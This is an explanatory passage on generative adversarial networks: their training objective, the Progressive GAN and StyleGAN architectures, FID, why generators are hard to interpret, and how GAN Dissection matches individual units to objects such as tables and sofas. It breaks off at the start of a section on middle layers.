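# How generative adversarial networks represent objects, and why their workings are hard to explain

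## What is a generative adversarial network, and what would explain one?

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a machine-learning system of two neural networks that learns from a collection of images to produce new images of the same kind. The generator turns a list of random numbers, called the latent vector, into an image. The discriminator estimates the probability that an image came from the training collection and not from the generator. The two networks train together and against each other, and afterwards engineers usually keep only the generator. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the method and likened the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to police, with both sides improving until nobody can tell the counterfeit notes from the real ones.

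Within four years GANs were producing photorealistic bedrooms, kitchens and churches. The training images had no object labels, so the generator was never given the concept of a door or a tree. Yet the doors in its pictures appear on buildings and not on trees. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) asked whether objects emerge purely as patterns of pixels or whether the generator contains internal variables that correspond to doors and trees. If it does, a further question is whether those variables cause the objects to appear or are only correlated with them.

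### The training game

Goodfellow and colleagues wrote the contest as a single formula:

$$\min_{G} \max_{D} V(D, G) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}(x)}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_{z}(z)}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

In this formula, x is an image, and x ∼ p_data means that x is drawn at random from the distribution of real images. D(x) is the discriminator's output for that image, a number between 0 and 1 that estimates the probability that the image is real. The latent vector z is drawn at random from a fixed distribution p_z, and G(z) is the image the generator makes from it. D(G(z)) is therefore the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a generated image is real, and 1 − D(G(z)) is its estimate of the probability that the image is generated. The symbol 𝔼 means the average over many draws, log is the natural logarithm, and V, the value of the game, is the sum of the two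 averages. The min and max in front of V mean choosing the discriminator that makes V as large as possible and the generator that makes this maximum as small as possible. Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) describes such a game as a minimisation in an outer loop and a maximisation in an inner loop.

For example, a discriminator that gives every real image 0.9 and every generated image 0.1 reaches V = log 0.9 + log 0.9, about −0.21. A discriminator that cannot tell real images from generated ones gives 0.5 to every image, and V drops to −log 4, about −1.39.

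For any fixed generator, the best possible discriminator has a simple form:

$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_g(x)}$$

where p_g is the distribution of generated images. If an image is three times as probable under the real distribution as under the generator's, the best output is 0.75. Goodfellow and colleagues showed that with this discriminator in place V equals −log 4 plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions that is zero only when they coincide. The game therefore has one optimum, at which the generator reproduces the distribution of real images exactly and the discriminator outputs 1/2 everywhere. The proof allows the two players to be any functions whatever. Real networks have a limited number of weights, and Goodfellow and colleagues conceded that for them the guarantee lapses.

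In practice, training alternates between updating the discriminator on a batch of real and generated images and updating the generator. The generator's update uses latent vectors but no real images, so everything the generator learns about how real rooms look comes through the discriminator as a gradient, a list of the small changes to the generator's weights that would most improve its score. Early in training, when the discriminator confidently rejects every generated image, the original formula gives a very weak gradient. Raising D(G(z)) from 0.001 to 0.002 changes log(1 − D(G(z))) by only about 0.001. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore trained the generator to maximise log D(G(z)) instead, which changes by 0.69 for the same step.

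Training can still fail. If the generator trains too long against an unchanged discriminator, it may map many latent vectors to the same image. Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, proved that training reaches a local equilibrium if the two networks have suitably different learning rates. But the proof assumes smooth activation functions, which excludes the widely used rectified linear ones.

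### From 512 numbers to a picture

Bau and colleagues ran their experiments on Progressive GAN, which Karras, Aila and colleagues developed at the chip company NVIDIA and described in *Progressive Growing of GANs for Improved Quality, Stability, and Variation* (2017). Training starts with a generator and a discriminator for images of 4×4 pixels and adds layers one resolution at a time, so the networks learn large-scale structure before detail. Karras and colleagues mostly used a Wasserstein loss instead of the formula above, so the discriminator returns an unbounded score rather than a probability. They also trained a separate network for each of the 30 categories in LSUN, a large photograph collection, so a generator trained on kitchens produces only kitchens.

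Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) studied such a kitchen generator in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*. Its 15 convolutional layers turn a latent vector of 512 random numbers into an image of 256×256 pixels. The layer sizes below follow from Karras and colleagues' specification for their 1024×1024 network, without its last two doublings of resolution.

| Grid size | Convolutional layers | Grids per layer |
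|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 1, 2 | 512 |
| 8×8 | 3, 4 | 512 |
| 16×16 | 5, 6 | 512 |
| 32×32 | 7, 8 | 512 |
| 64×64 | 9, 10 | 256 |
| 128×128 | 11, 12 | 128 |
| 256×256 | 13, 14 | 64 |
| 256×256 | 15 | 3 (red, green, blue) |

The first layer turns the 512 latent numbers into 512 grids of 4×4 values. Each value is a weighted sum of all the latent numbers, so each latent number can affect any part of the picture. The second layer is an ordinary convolution, in which each new value is a weighted sum of the 3×3 neighbourhood around the same position in all 512 grids from the first layer, with the same weights at every position. Then the network doubles the resolution by copying each value into a 2×2 block, and applies two more convolutions to the enlarged grids. After six doublings the grids are 256×256, and a last layer combines the 64 that remain into the red, green and blue channels of the picture.

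Two operations between the layers make the computation nonlinear. The network multiplies negative values by 0.2 and rescales the values at each position to a fixed overall size. Because of the rescaling, a large value in one grid shrinks the values in all the other grids at that position.

Each grid is a feature map, and the channel that produces it is a unit. A unit in layer 4 has 64 values, one for each position in an 8×8 grid, and each position corresponds to a patch of 32×32 pixels in the finished picture. The unit computes these values from the layer below using 4,608 weights (3×3×512). About nine tenths of the network's roughly 23 million trained parameters are in layers 1 to 8, which have coarse grids of 32×32 or smaller.

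### How StyleGAN differs

In Progressive GAN the latent vector enters at the bottom and nowhere else. Karras, Laine and Aila (2018), in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks*, changed this. Their generator, StyleGAN, starts from a 4×4 block of values that training has fixed and that is the same for every picture. The latent vector z goes first into a separate mapping network of eight layers, which turns it into another list of 512 numbers, w. From w the generator derives a set of "styles" for every convolutional layer, and these act on each feature map x_i as follows:

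$$\text{AdaIN}(x_i, y) = y_{s,i}\,\frac{x_i - \mu(x_i)}{\sigma(x_i)} + y_{b,i}$$

For each feature map i, the generator subtracts the map's mean μ, divides by its standard deviation σ, multiplies by a scale y_s,i and adds an offset y_b,i. The scale for one feature map is called a style channel. It is the same at every position, so a style can strengthen or weaken a feature across the whole picture but cannot by itself place the feature on the left or the right. StyleGAN adds random noise to each pixel after each convolution to create detail that varies from place to place, such as the placement of individual hairs.

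The mapping network matters for interpretation because it can separate features that would be tangled in z. Suppose a training set contains no long-haired men. The distribution of z is fixed in advance and has no gaps, so the function from z to images has to warp to avoid the missing combination, which tangles hair length and sex in z. The distribution of w isn't fixed, so the mapping network can undo much of this warping. Karras and colleagues also generated faces by combining styles from two latent vectors. The styles of the coarsest layers (4×4 and 8×8) carried over pose, face shape and eyeglasses, while those of the finest layers carried over mainly the colour scheme and microstructure.

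StyleGAN2 later moved the normalisation into the convolution itself to get rid of blemishes that looked like water drops, and StyleGAN3 removed cues that had tied fine detail to fixed pixel coordinates (De Mitri, Wang and Huber, 2025, *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data*).

### What became of GANs

Diffusion models have largely replaced GANs for general image generation. A diffusion model also starts from random numbers, but it produces a picture by removing noise in a series of steps, each requiring a pass through the network, whereas a GAN needs only one pass. Recent work on fast generation tends to start from a trained diffusion model and add GAN-style adversarial training to cut the number of steps. In adversarial distillation, as *Understanding Diffusion Acceleration* (2026) describes it, a discriminator compares the output of a fast "student" network with real data or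 with samples from the slow "teacher". According to *High-Fidelity Two-Step Image Generation via Teacher-Aligned End-to-End Distillation* (2026), this practice is common, and the discriminator is often a frozen copy of the diffusion model with a few small trainable parts on top. For one-step generation, *ImageRAGTurbo* (2026) reports better results from adversarial training than from self-consistency training, another way of teaching a student to skip steps. *Stable Audio 3* (2026) also uses an adversarial loss to turn a pretrained audio model into a one-step generator.

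It is less clear how much the discriminator contributes to such systems. Zheng and Yang (2025), in *Revisiting Diffusion Models*, found that a GAN objective could convert a diffusion model into a one-step generator without a distillation loss, and *ROAD* (2026) extends purely adversarial training to large-scale text-to-image models. But Zheng and Yang also obtained strong results with 85% of the parameters frozen and only 200,000 images. They concluded that diffusion training had already given the network most of its abilities and that the GAN phase unlocked them. If they are right, a current one-step generator's internal representation of the world comes mainly from diffusion training, and new experiments are needed to tell whether findings about the units of a Progressive GAN apply to it.

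Researchers continue to study GANs trained from scratch, for instance where data are scarce. De Mitri and colleagues reviewed that work and still described GAN training as notoriously unstable.

### Two measuring instruments

To study objects inside a generator, researchers need to know which objects its pictures contain. Hundreds of thousands of pictures are too many to label by hand, so they use a segmentation model, a separate network that assigns object classes to the pixels of an image. Bau and colleagues used the one from *Unified Perceptual Parsing for Scene Understanding* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2018). The model was trained on human annotations of scenes and could mark 336 classes of object, 29 parts of large objects and 25 materials. The method can identify only what these classes cover. One unit in a generator of living-room pictures responded consistently to the white bars at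 the top and bottom of letterboxed pictures, but it received no confident label because the segmentation model had no class for them.

The other instrument measures how realistic the pictures are as a group. Heusel and colleagues devised the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) for this. They passed the real images and 50,000 generated ones through Inception-v3, a network trained to classify photographs, and recorded the values in a late layer. Each collection then becomes a cloud of points, which they summarised by its mean m and its covariance matrix C (how far the values spread and how they vary together). With the subscript w for the real images, the squared distance is

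$$d^2 = \|m - m_w\|_2^2 + \text{Tr}\left(C + C_w - 2(C\,C_w)^{1/2}\right)$$

The first term compares the centres of the two clouds. The second compares their shapes, with Tr standing for the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A lower score is better, and identical clouds give zero. To test the measure, Heusel and colleagues added increasing amounts of damage to photographs of faces, using noise, blur, black rectangles and swirls, and also mixed in unrelated pictures. FID rose steadily with the damage, while the Inception Score, the older measure, fluctuated and sometimes improved as the damage increased.

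FID depends on how it is computed, so small differences between papers are unreliable. For Progressive GAN on the same set of celebrity faces, Karras and colleagues reported 7.30 in 2017, and the StyleGAN paper reported 7.79 a year later. On a newer set of faces, FID improved from 8.04 with Progressive GAN to 4.40 with StyleGAN within a single paper, which is much too large a difference to attribute to how FID was computed. But FID gives one number for a whole collection of images, so it doesn't show whether particular objects are present, such as ovens in kitchens.

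### Matching, causing and computing

Let r be the values of all the units in one layer of a Progressive GAN. The layers up to that point compute r from the latent vector, and the later layers compute the picture from r alone. As Bau and colleagues pointed out, r must therefore contain the information about every object in the picture. The argument is weaker for StyleGAN, whose later layers also receive styles and noise. We need to explain how r represents that information, which can be understood in more or less detail.

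The weakest claim about a unit is that it matches an object. This means that, across many pictures, the regions where its feature map takes high values overlap with the regions where the segmentation model finds, for example, trees. Researchers score the overlap by intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the two regions share divided by the total area they cover. A unit that matches trees in a classifier would be called a tree detector, but that term is misleading in a generator because the unit takes its value before the picture exists, as Bau and colleagues stressed in 2020. A match also does not establish that the unit makes trees, since it might only tint foliage that other units have already put in place.

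To test whether a unit causes trees to appear, researchers can force it to zero, which they call ablation, and see whether the trees vanish, or force it to a high value and see whether trees appear. A generator suits such experiments unusually well because the same latent vector always produces the same picture. An experimenter can therefore change one unit, hold everything else at that layer constant and attribute any difference in the picture to that change. But the count of tree pixels still comes from the segmentation model. If that model mislabels generated pictures, this weakens the evidence that the unit causes trees as well as the evidence that its activity matches where they appear.

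To explain the computation, we would also need to know how the early layers produce the unit's value from 512 random numbers, and how the later layers turn a high value at one position of an 8×8 grid into a trunk, branches and leaves that suit the surrounding scene. The explanation should also predict the results of untried interventions. A generator of church scenes shows that we can know which units cause an object to appear without knowing how the network computes it. Bau and colleagues forced the same 20 units to the same values at different positions. This produced a door on a wall, in a size and style that fitted the building, but nothing in the sky. They listed why no door appears in the sky, and how the later layers suppress the signal, among the questions their method could not answer.

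## Why is a trained generator hard to explain?

Anyone with a copy of a generator can read all its weights and record every value it computes while producing an image. Bau and colleagues had this access to their generator of church images and still could not explain why a door appears on a wall and not in the sky. The difficulty comes partly from what GAN training rewards and partly from the kind of function a generator is.

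### The same pictures from different latent axes

During training, the generator's score depends only on its finished pictures. Two generators that produce the same pictures with the same frequency get the same score, even if they use the latent vector very differently.

Suppose that a generator G of street scenes has a latent vector of only two numbers, z₁ and z₂, which are independent and follow a standard Gaussian distribution. In G, z₁ sets the width of a door and z₂ sets the height of a tree, so both numbers are easy to interpret. Now let R be a rotation by 45 degrees, and let a second generator G′ rotate its latent vector before passing it to G:

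$$G'(z) = G(Rz) = G\left(\frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt{2}},\ \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

Raising z₁ in G′ widens the door and also makes the tree taller, and neither latent number controls one object alone. But the Gaussian density is

$$p(z) = \frac{1}{2\pi}\, e^{-(z_1^2 + z_2^2)/2}$$

Suppose R is a rotation of the latent space and G′ is the generator that turns z into the picture G(Rz). The probability density of z depends only on its distance from the origin, which a rotation doesn't change. Rz therefore has the same distribution as z, and G′ produces the same distribution of pictures as G. Every discriminator gives the two generators the same average score, so the training objective has the same value for both. G′ doesn't need a more complicated network either, because the first layer of a Progressive GAN computes weighted sums of the latent numbers, and multiplying its weights by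 R turns G into G′ exactly.

The argument is weaker for the units inside the network. Each unit multiplies its value by 0.2 if the value is negative. Rotating a layer's values before this step changes the result in a way that the next layer generally cannot undo. This makes the individual units of a layer special in a way that the individual latent numbers are not, but the training objective still does not reward a unit for matching an object.

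The ambiguity would remain even if the latent distribution had no rotational symmetry. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proved a theorem about any latent vector z made of two or more independent numbers, each with a probability density. There are infinitely many one-to-one functions f from the range of z onto itself for which f(z) has the same distribution as z, but every number in f(z) depends on every number in z almost everywhere.

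For example, a generator might take two independent latent numbers, each distributed uniformly between 0 and 1. We can transform each number so that it follows a Gaussian distribution, rotate the pair by 45 degrees, and convert the results back to the range from 0 to 1. The Gaussian step is needed because a 45-degree rotation doesn't map the square of possible values onto itself. The point (0.5, 0.5) stays where it is, while (0.84, 0.5) becomes (1, 0), rotates to (0.71, 0.71) and returns as (0.76, 0.76). Changing only the first old number therefore changes both new ones, yet the new pair is also uniform and independent.

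A representation is called disentangled if each of its numbers tracks one factor of variation, such as the width of a door. A learning method that receives only images cannot determine whether z or f(z) produced them, and a representation that is disentangled with respect to one is entangled with respect to the other. Locatello and colleagues concluded that learning disentangled representations without labels requires assumptions about both the model and the data. Such learning may still succeed in practice, because real images have structure that a suitable architecture might exploit.

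Researchers tested six methods for encouraging disentanglement by training more than 12,000 models, using six strengths of each method, 50 random seeds and seven datasets with known factors. The results don't transfer directly to GANs because the models were variational autoencoders, which compress an image into a few numbers (ten in this study) and rebuild it from them. On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. Method and strength together explained 59%, and the rest was due to the random seed. Measures that need no labels, such as how accurately a model rebuilt its images, did not reliably predict which runs were good. A longer version of the study, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), also reports that a representation can count as disentangled by one score but not by another.

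Research on independent component analysis, the recovery of independent sources from their mixtures, shows which assumptions would be enough to identify the sources. According to *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026), nonlinear mixtures can be separated into independent components in infinitely many ways unless one adds structure. One can recover the sources, up to their order and a separate transformation of each, by also observing an auxiliary variable that shifts their distribution enough, such as a time segment or a class label. *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (2026) describes this as the dominant approach, and *PDGMM-VAE* (2026) also lists sparsity and restrictions on the mixing function. A GAN trained on unordered photographs of kitchens has no auxiliary variable. If its internal values nevertheless line up with objects, the cause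 must lie in the architecture, the training procedure or the photographs.

Beyond the choice of axes, the adversarial objective leaves open which latent vector becomes which image, because it compares only distributions of images (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2025, *Adversarial Flow Models*). Suppose half the training photographs show kitchens and half show bedrooms, and z is a single Gaussian number. A generator could turn negative values into kitchens and positive values into bedrooms, or the reverse. It could also turn values between −0.67 and 0.67 into kitchens and all others into bedrooms, since half of all draws fall in that interval. When Lin and colleagues trained GANs on a simple one-dimensional dataset, different initial weights led to different maps. Flow matching, a relative of diffusion training, instead has a single correct target. A finding about one trained GAN may therefore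 not hold for another trained on the same photographs, so researchers have to check whether it recurs.

### One score against 196,608 pixel values

When Bau and colleagues began their work, most methods for explaining neural networks dealt with classifiers. A classifier gives a photograph a score for "church", and we can ask how much each pixel contributed to that score. The answer is one value per pixel, so researchers can display it as a heatmap, which might highlight the steeple.

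A 256×256 colour picture consists of 196,608 values. Describing how each value responds to each of the 512 latent numbers takes about 100 million derivatives, which hold only for small changes around that picture. If the picture shows a door, no single derivative describes how the whole door changes. The derivatives for one latent number mix changes to the door, the wall and the sky, and those for one pixel value concern a single spot of colour. To study the door, a researcher must first reduce the picture to one number, such as the count of pixels that a segmentation model labels as door, and then trace that number back through the generator. The concept of a door then comes from the segmentation model, not the generator.

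The pixel values also depend on one another. A given pixel on a church wall could plausibly be dark, as part of a door frame, or pale, as stone. But if the left side of a frame is present, the right side should appear at a suitable distance, in the same colour, with a threshold below it. Suppose a door could equally well stand on the left or the right of the wall. Averaging the two pictures would give every pixel its correct average value but show two half-transparent doors. Explaining each pixel on its own would miss the coordination between distant pixels that makes the scene coherent.

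The discriminator gives a whole picture one score, and we could trace that score back to the latent vector. We would learn which changes make the discriminator score the picture as more real, but not why the picture contains a door. At the theoretical optimum we would learn nothing, because the discriminator gives every image a score of 1/2.

### Information that is present and information that is encoded

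To look for a representation of a door inside a generator, one can train a second network to predict, from the values in one layer, whether the picture will contain a door. In a Progressive GAN, a powerful enough second network is certain to succeed, because the remaining layers of the generator followed by the segmentation model already form such a network, and they recover the segmentation model's label perfectly. The same is true of the latent vector, although nobody would call a list of 512 random numbers a representation of a door. Success therefore shows only that the layer contains the information, not how the layer encodes it.

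Whether a layer contains information about an object is a separate question from how simply it encodes that information. Suppose that two units each take the value +1 or −1, independently and equally often, and that a door appears exactly when their values differ. The two values together determine whether there is a door, but knowing only the first leaves the chance of a door at one half. A weighted sum of the two values with a cut-off cannot classify all four combinations correctly either. If the first unit were instead +1 whenever a door appears and −1 otherwise, the layer would contain the same information about doors in a much simpler code. For this reason, a probe, a model trained to read a property from internal values, is informative only if it is simple, since a complicated probe might itself perform the later layers' computation.

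Bau and colleagues turned this into a testable condition. A layer explicitly represents an object at certain positions if we can divide the layer's units there into two groups, one that the object mainly depends on and one that has little effect on it. This is stricter than being able to predict the object from the units' values, because it concerns how later layers use those values. It also assumes that the representation can be separated unit by unit, but a layer might store an object as a direction across many units, and that direction might overlap with the directions for other objects (superposition). In the generator whose layers they compared, almost none of the first layer's units matched an object class well, although that layer determines the whole picture.

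If the latent vector enters a generator at several layers, some layers may not contain the information about a given object. *Scalable GANs with Transformers* (Hyun, Lee and Heo, 2025) describes generators built from transformer blocks, in which each position can draw on all the others. The latent vector scales the values in every block. In the first versions, the values in the early blocks hardly changed with the latent vector, and removing those blocks altered the pictures only slightly. Most of what distinguishes one picture from another must have entered later. In such a network, one has to find where the information about an object enters before asking how a layer encodes it.

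### No likelihood and no route back

A GAN defines its distribution of images only through a sampling procedure, which is to draw z and then compute G(z). Li and Malik (2018), in *On the Implicit Assumptions of GANs*, call this an implicit model and note that there is usually no formula for the likelihood of a given image and no practical way to compute it numerically.

A trained generator is hard to explain partly because its input has far fewer dimensions than its output. With 512 latent numbers, its possible pictures form a surface of at most 512 dimensions in a space of 196,608. Such a surface has no volume, so almost every possible image lies off it, and the generator has no ordinary probability density over images. Even to calculate a picture's density along the surface, we would have to find every latent vector that produces the picture and add up their contributions.

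GANs are hard to explain partly because they do not let us compute the likelihood of a given image. If they did, we could paste a door onto the wall in one copy of a church picture and into the sky in another, then compute how much more probable the first is under the model. Instead, we can only generate pictures and count how often doors appear in each place. If one picture in a million has a door in the sky, we need about a million pictures to expect one example, and without an example we cannot tell whether the generator makes such pictures rarely or never. Adversarial training also lacks the heavy penalty that maximum-likelihood training imposes when a model gives any training image a very low density. A generator may therefore omit some kinds of content altogether (mode dropping) and have no internal representation of them to find.

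A basic GAN also has no network that turns an image back into a latent vector. To learn how a generator would represent a particular photograph, a researcher has to search for a latent vector z whose image G(z) resembles it. The search starts from a guess, compares G(z) with the photograph, adjusts z to reduce the difference, and repeats. It can get stuck at a poor match, and an exact match may not exist. Experiments on the generator's own pictures avoid this problem because the latent vector is known, but they show only how the generator handles scenes it can already make.

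### What is known about why training works

If we understood how training produces a good generator, we would have a better idea of what to look for inside one. The classic proof assumes unlimited networks and, as Li and Malik stress, access to the true distribution of images. In practice, training has only a finite set of photographs. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between a finite set and any continuous distribution is log 2, its largest possible value. With the best possible discriminator, the value of the game is then −log 4 + 2 log 2 = 0 for every such generator, good or bad. This discriminator has memorised the training photographs and rejects everything else, so its score provides no guidance for improving the generator. GANs still learn in practice, which suggests that their success depends on the limits of their discriminators.

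Engineers meanwhile accumulated techniques that seemed to help. In *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) investigated which of them are necessary. They started with the loss, using a very small GAN to show how training can fail. All its real data are the number 0, the generator outputs a single number θ, and the discriminator is a straight line through the origin, D(x) = ψx. The only equilibrium is where θ and ψ are both zero. Whenever θ is not zero, training tilts the line to separate θ from 0. The tilt pushes θ back through zero and out the other side, and then the line tilts the other way. For very small training steps, θ² + ψ² stays constant, so the pair circles the equilibrium and never reaches it.

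The remedy is to penalise steep discriminators. Two such penalties are

$$R_1 = \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}\left[\|\nabla_x D(x)\|^2\right], \qquad R_2 = \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_g}\left[\|\nabla_x D(x)\|^2\right]$$

where ∇ₓD(x) measures how sharply the discriminator's output changes with the pixel values and γ sets the strength of the penalty. R₁ applies to real images and R₂ to generated ones. In the small example both equal γψ²/2. This pulls ψ towards zero, and training that starts close to the equilibrium now reaches it.

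Huang and colleagues combined these penalties with an existing "relativistic" loss, which depends on the difference between the discriminator's scores for a real and a generated image. If a loss treats the two scores separately, a generator can do well by moving all its images just past a single boundary, even if they are nearly identical. Comparing each generated image with a real one discourages this.

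They proved that training with this loss and either penalty converges when it starts close to an equilibrium and the learning rate is small enough. The proof also assumes that the generator can reproduce the real distribution exactly and that the discriminator can detect any small departure from it. *Image Generation Models* (2026) also says that penalties of this kind give local convergence and that the Wasserstein loss does not guarantee it. The usual gradient penalty for the Wasserstein loss pushes the discriminator's slope towards 1 instead of 0, so the generator is still pushed after it has matched the data. Progressive GAN used mainly a Wasserstein loss, so the convergence proof doesn't cover the generators that Bau and colleagues dissected.

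The proof covers only training that starts near equilibrium, and experiments showed how much this restriction matters. Huang and colleagues trained small networks on StackedMNIST, a dataset with 1,000 combinations of handwritten digits. R₁ alone is sufficient for the proof, but training with it diverged under both the standard and the relativistic loss. This is probably because real and generated images are far apart early in training, so a penalty on real images has little effect on the discriminator's slope at the generated ones. With both penalties, the generator trained with the standard loss produced 693 of the 1,000 combinations, and the one trained with the relativistic loss produced all of them. The proof helped Huang and colleagues choose a loss, but it doesn't explain why training succeeds from random initial weights.

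They then removed ten features from StyleGAN2 and rebuilt the network in stages. These included the mapping network, the styles, the added noise and a component that gives the discriminator a measure of how much the images in a batch vary. They stopped training at each stage once the discriminator had processed five million real images.

| Stage | FID on faces at 256×256 pixels |
|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | 7.52 |
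| Ten features removed | 12.46 |
| New loss added | 11.65 |
| Modern residual blocks, which add a block's input to its output | 9.95 |
| Wider blocks with grouped convolutions | 7.05 |

After full training, the final model, R3GAN, scored 2.75, better than StyleGAN2's 3.78. The deleted features are therefore dispensable, although the older architecture scored much worse without them. The new loss directly accounts for only 0.81 of the 5.41 points that the model regained, and architectural changes account for the rest. Huang and colleagues argue that the new loss made training stable enough for those changes. Other customary choices were harder to give up, because training often failed without a gradient penalty, with a higher learning rate or momentum, or with normalisation layers in the networks.

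Styles and the mapping network give researchers convenient controls over StyleGAN, but R3GAN makes realistic faces without them, so an explanation based on these parts wouldn't apply to GANs in general. R3GAN is no easier to inspect. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that it lacks features designed for finding the latent vector of a given image or for controlling properties separately.

Larger networks needed further changes. Hyun and colleagues used an approximate version of the same loss, and training often diverged when they only enlarged their transformers. They stabilised it by lowering the learning rate in proportion to the number of channels, and made the early blocks useful by also training intermediate outputs. Their largest model reached an FID of 2.18 on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. But they also trained the discriminator to match the features of an existing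 vision model, so the result doesn't show what the adversarial loss can do alone.

Lin and colleagues tried the relativistic loss with both penalties on a standard transformer. Training diverged at all three penalty strengths, with FIDs between 172 and 178 after 20 epochs. They then made z the same size as the generator's output and added a term that penalises the distance between z and G(z), which favours one map from noise to images. In the best setting, FID fell to 54 after 20 epochs. After 100 epochs, it reached 8.5 when the term's weight declined during training and 29.4 when the weight stayed constant. They attribute the original failure to the generator drifting among the infinitely many maps that fit the data. If they are right, the ambiguity that makes a GAN's latent vector hard to interpret also makes the GAN hard to train. The experiment doesn't prove this, because the added term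 also gives the generator a training signal that doesn't depend on the discriminator, and that alone might have stabilised training.

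## Do single units in a generator match objects?

GAN training does not reward a generator for devoting a unit to tables or sofas, so researchers have to measure whether any unit matches an object. Their method, dissection, was first used on classifiers. In *Network Dissection* (2017), Bau, Zhou and colleagues ran annotated photographs through image classifiers and recorded where in each photograph a unit took its highest values. They compared those places with the annotations, which covered 1,197 kinds of object, part, scene, material, texture and colour. A generator takes no photographs as input, so in 2018 Bau and colleagues compared its units with a segmentation model's labels for the pictures it makes.

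### How dissection works

The researchers draw a latent vector, run the generator, and save the finished picture together with the feature map of the unit they are studying. The segmentation model then marks every pixel that belongs to a given class, such as trees. A unit in layer 4 has only 8×8 values, so the researchers enlarge its feature map to the 256×256 pixels of the picture by interpolating between the values. Wherever the enlarged map exceeds a threshold, they count the unit as active. They now have two masks of the same size, one showing where the unit is active and the other where the trees are. The score for unit u and class c is the intersection over union of the two masks:

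$$\text{IoU}_{u,c} = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{z}\left|\,(r_u^{\uparrow} > t_{u,c}) \wedge s_c(x)\,\right|}{\mathbb{E}_{z}\left|\,(r_u^{\uparrow} > t_{u,c}) \vee s_c(x)\,\right|}$$

Here x is the picture made from the latent vector z, s_c(x) is the mask of class c, r_u↑ is the enlarged feature map and t_u,c is the threshold. The symbol ∧ selects the pixels in both masks, and ∨ selects those in at least one. The vertical bars count the pixels, and 𝔼 averages the counts over many pictures.

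Suppose that in one picture the unit is active on 120 pixels, the segmentation model labels 150 pixels as tree, and 70 pixels are in both masks. Together the masks cover 120 + 150 − 70 = 200 pixels, so the IoU is 70/200 = 0.35. The formula averages the areas across pictures before dividing them, so activity in pictures without trees also lowers the score. If the unit is active on 40 pixels of a second picture that contains no tree, the masks still share 70 pixels but now cover 240, and the IoU falls to 70/240 ≈ 0.29.

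The score depends on the threshold, and a threshold that suits one unit may be far too high for another. In 2018 Bau and colleagues chose a separate threshold for each pair of unit and class:

$$t_{u,c} = \arg\max_{t} \frac{I\left(r_u^{\uparrow} > t;\ s_c(x)\right)}{H\left(r_u^{\uparrow} > t,\ s_c(x)\right)}$$

The numerator I is the mutual information of the two masks, which measures how much knowing one mask's value at a pixel reduces uncertainty about the other's. The denominator H is their joint entropy, the total uncertainty about the pair. Their ratio, the information quality ratio, is 0 if the masks are unrelated and 1 if each determines the other. The researchers chose the threshold with the highest ratio on one set of pictures and computed the scores on another. The table extends the example above, again with 150 tree pixels in a picture of 1,000.

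| Threshold | Active pixels | Active pixels on trees | IoU | Information quality ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 40 | 30 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| Middle | 120 | 70 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Low | 300 | 110 | 0.32 | 0.08 |

The rule selects the middle threshold. The low threshold gives almost the same mutual information (0.104 bits against 0.105), but its larger active area raises the joint entropy from 1.03 to 1.39 bits. In this example the middle threshold also gives the highest IoU, although the rule doesn't guarantee that.

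The researchers score each unit against every class and label it with the class that has the highest IoU. In their 2018 comparison of scene types, they counted the label as a match if the IoU was above 0.05 and the two masks agreed on more than 75% of all pixels. The second condition excludes, for example, a unit that is active everywhere. Its IoU with an object that covers a tenth of the picture area would be 0.10, but the two masks would agree on only 10% of the pixels.

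In 2020 Bau and colleagues used a simpler rule. They counted a unit as active wherever its value was in its top 1% over all positions and pictures, with the same cutoff for every class, and required an IoU above 0.04 for a match. This rule limits the scores of large objects. Because a unit is active on only 1% of pixels, its IoU with a class that covers a tenth of all pixels cannot exceed 0.10, and a class that covers more than a quarter cannot match any unit. The two papers' counts of matching units are therefore not comparable, even for similar generators.

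### Tables, sofas and stoves

In a generator of dining rooms, one unit in layer 3 matched tables with an IoU of 0.34 over 1,000 pictures. In a generator of living rooms, a unit in layer 4 matched sofas with an IoU of 0.29. If two masks are equal in size, an IoU of 0.34 means that about half of each overlaps the other. The tables differed in colour, material, shape, viewpoint and clutter, and Bau and colleagues wrote that the only obvious thing they had in common was being tables. This variety is good evidence that the unit doesn't just follow one particular pattern of pixels. The IoU alone is weaker evidence that the unit represents tables, since a unit that was active in the middle of every picture would also overlap with tables if they usually stood there.

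Other units also matched these objects. In the dining-room generator, 31 of the 512 units in the same layer matched tables or parts of tables. In layer 4 of the living-room generator, 65 of 512 units matched sofas. Someone who finds one unit that matches tables well therefore hasn't found the generator's whole representation of tables.

The classes that units matched depended on the training photographs, as we would expect if units follow the contents of the pictures. A kitchen generator had units for stoves, cabinets and the legs of tall stools. A conference-room generator had separate units for people's heads and bodies, and one for business suits. On their project page, Bau and colleagues list units for trees, domes, grass and towers in layer 4 of the church generator.

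Many units matched a part of an object better than the whole. To find such units, the researchers divided the box enclosing each object into top, bottom, left and right halves and added each half as a class. The left half of a sofa therefore counted as a part, though few people would call it one. In 2020 the segmentation model and these halves provided 1,452 part classes but only 335 whole-object classes, so a unit that matched neither type closely had over four times as many chances to match a part as a whole object.

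### Objects appear in the middle layers

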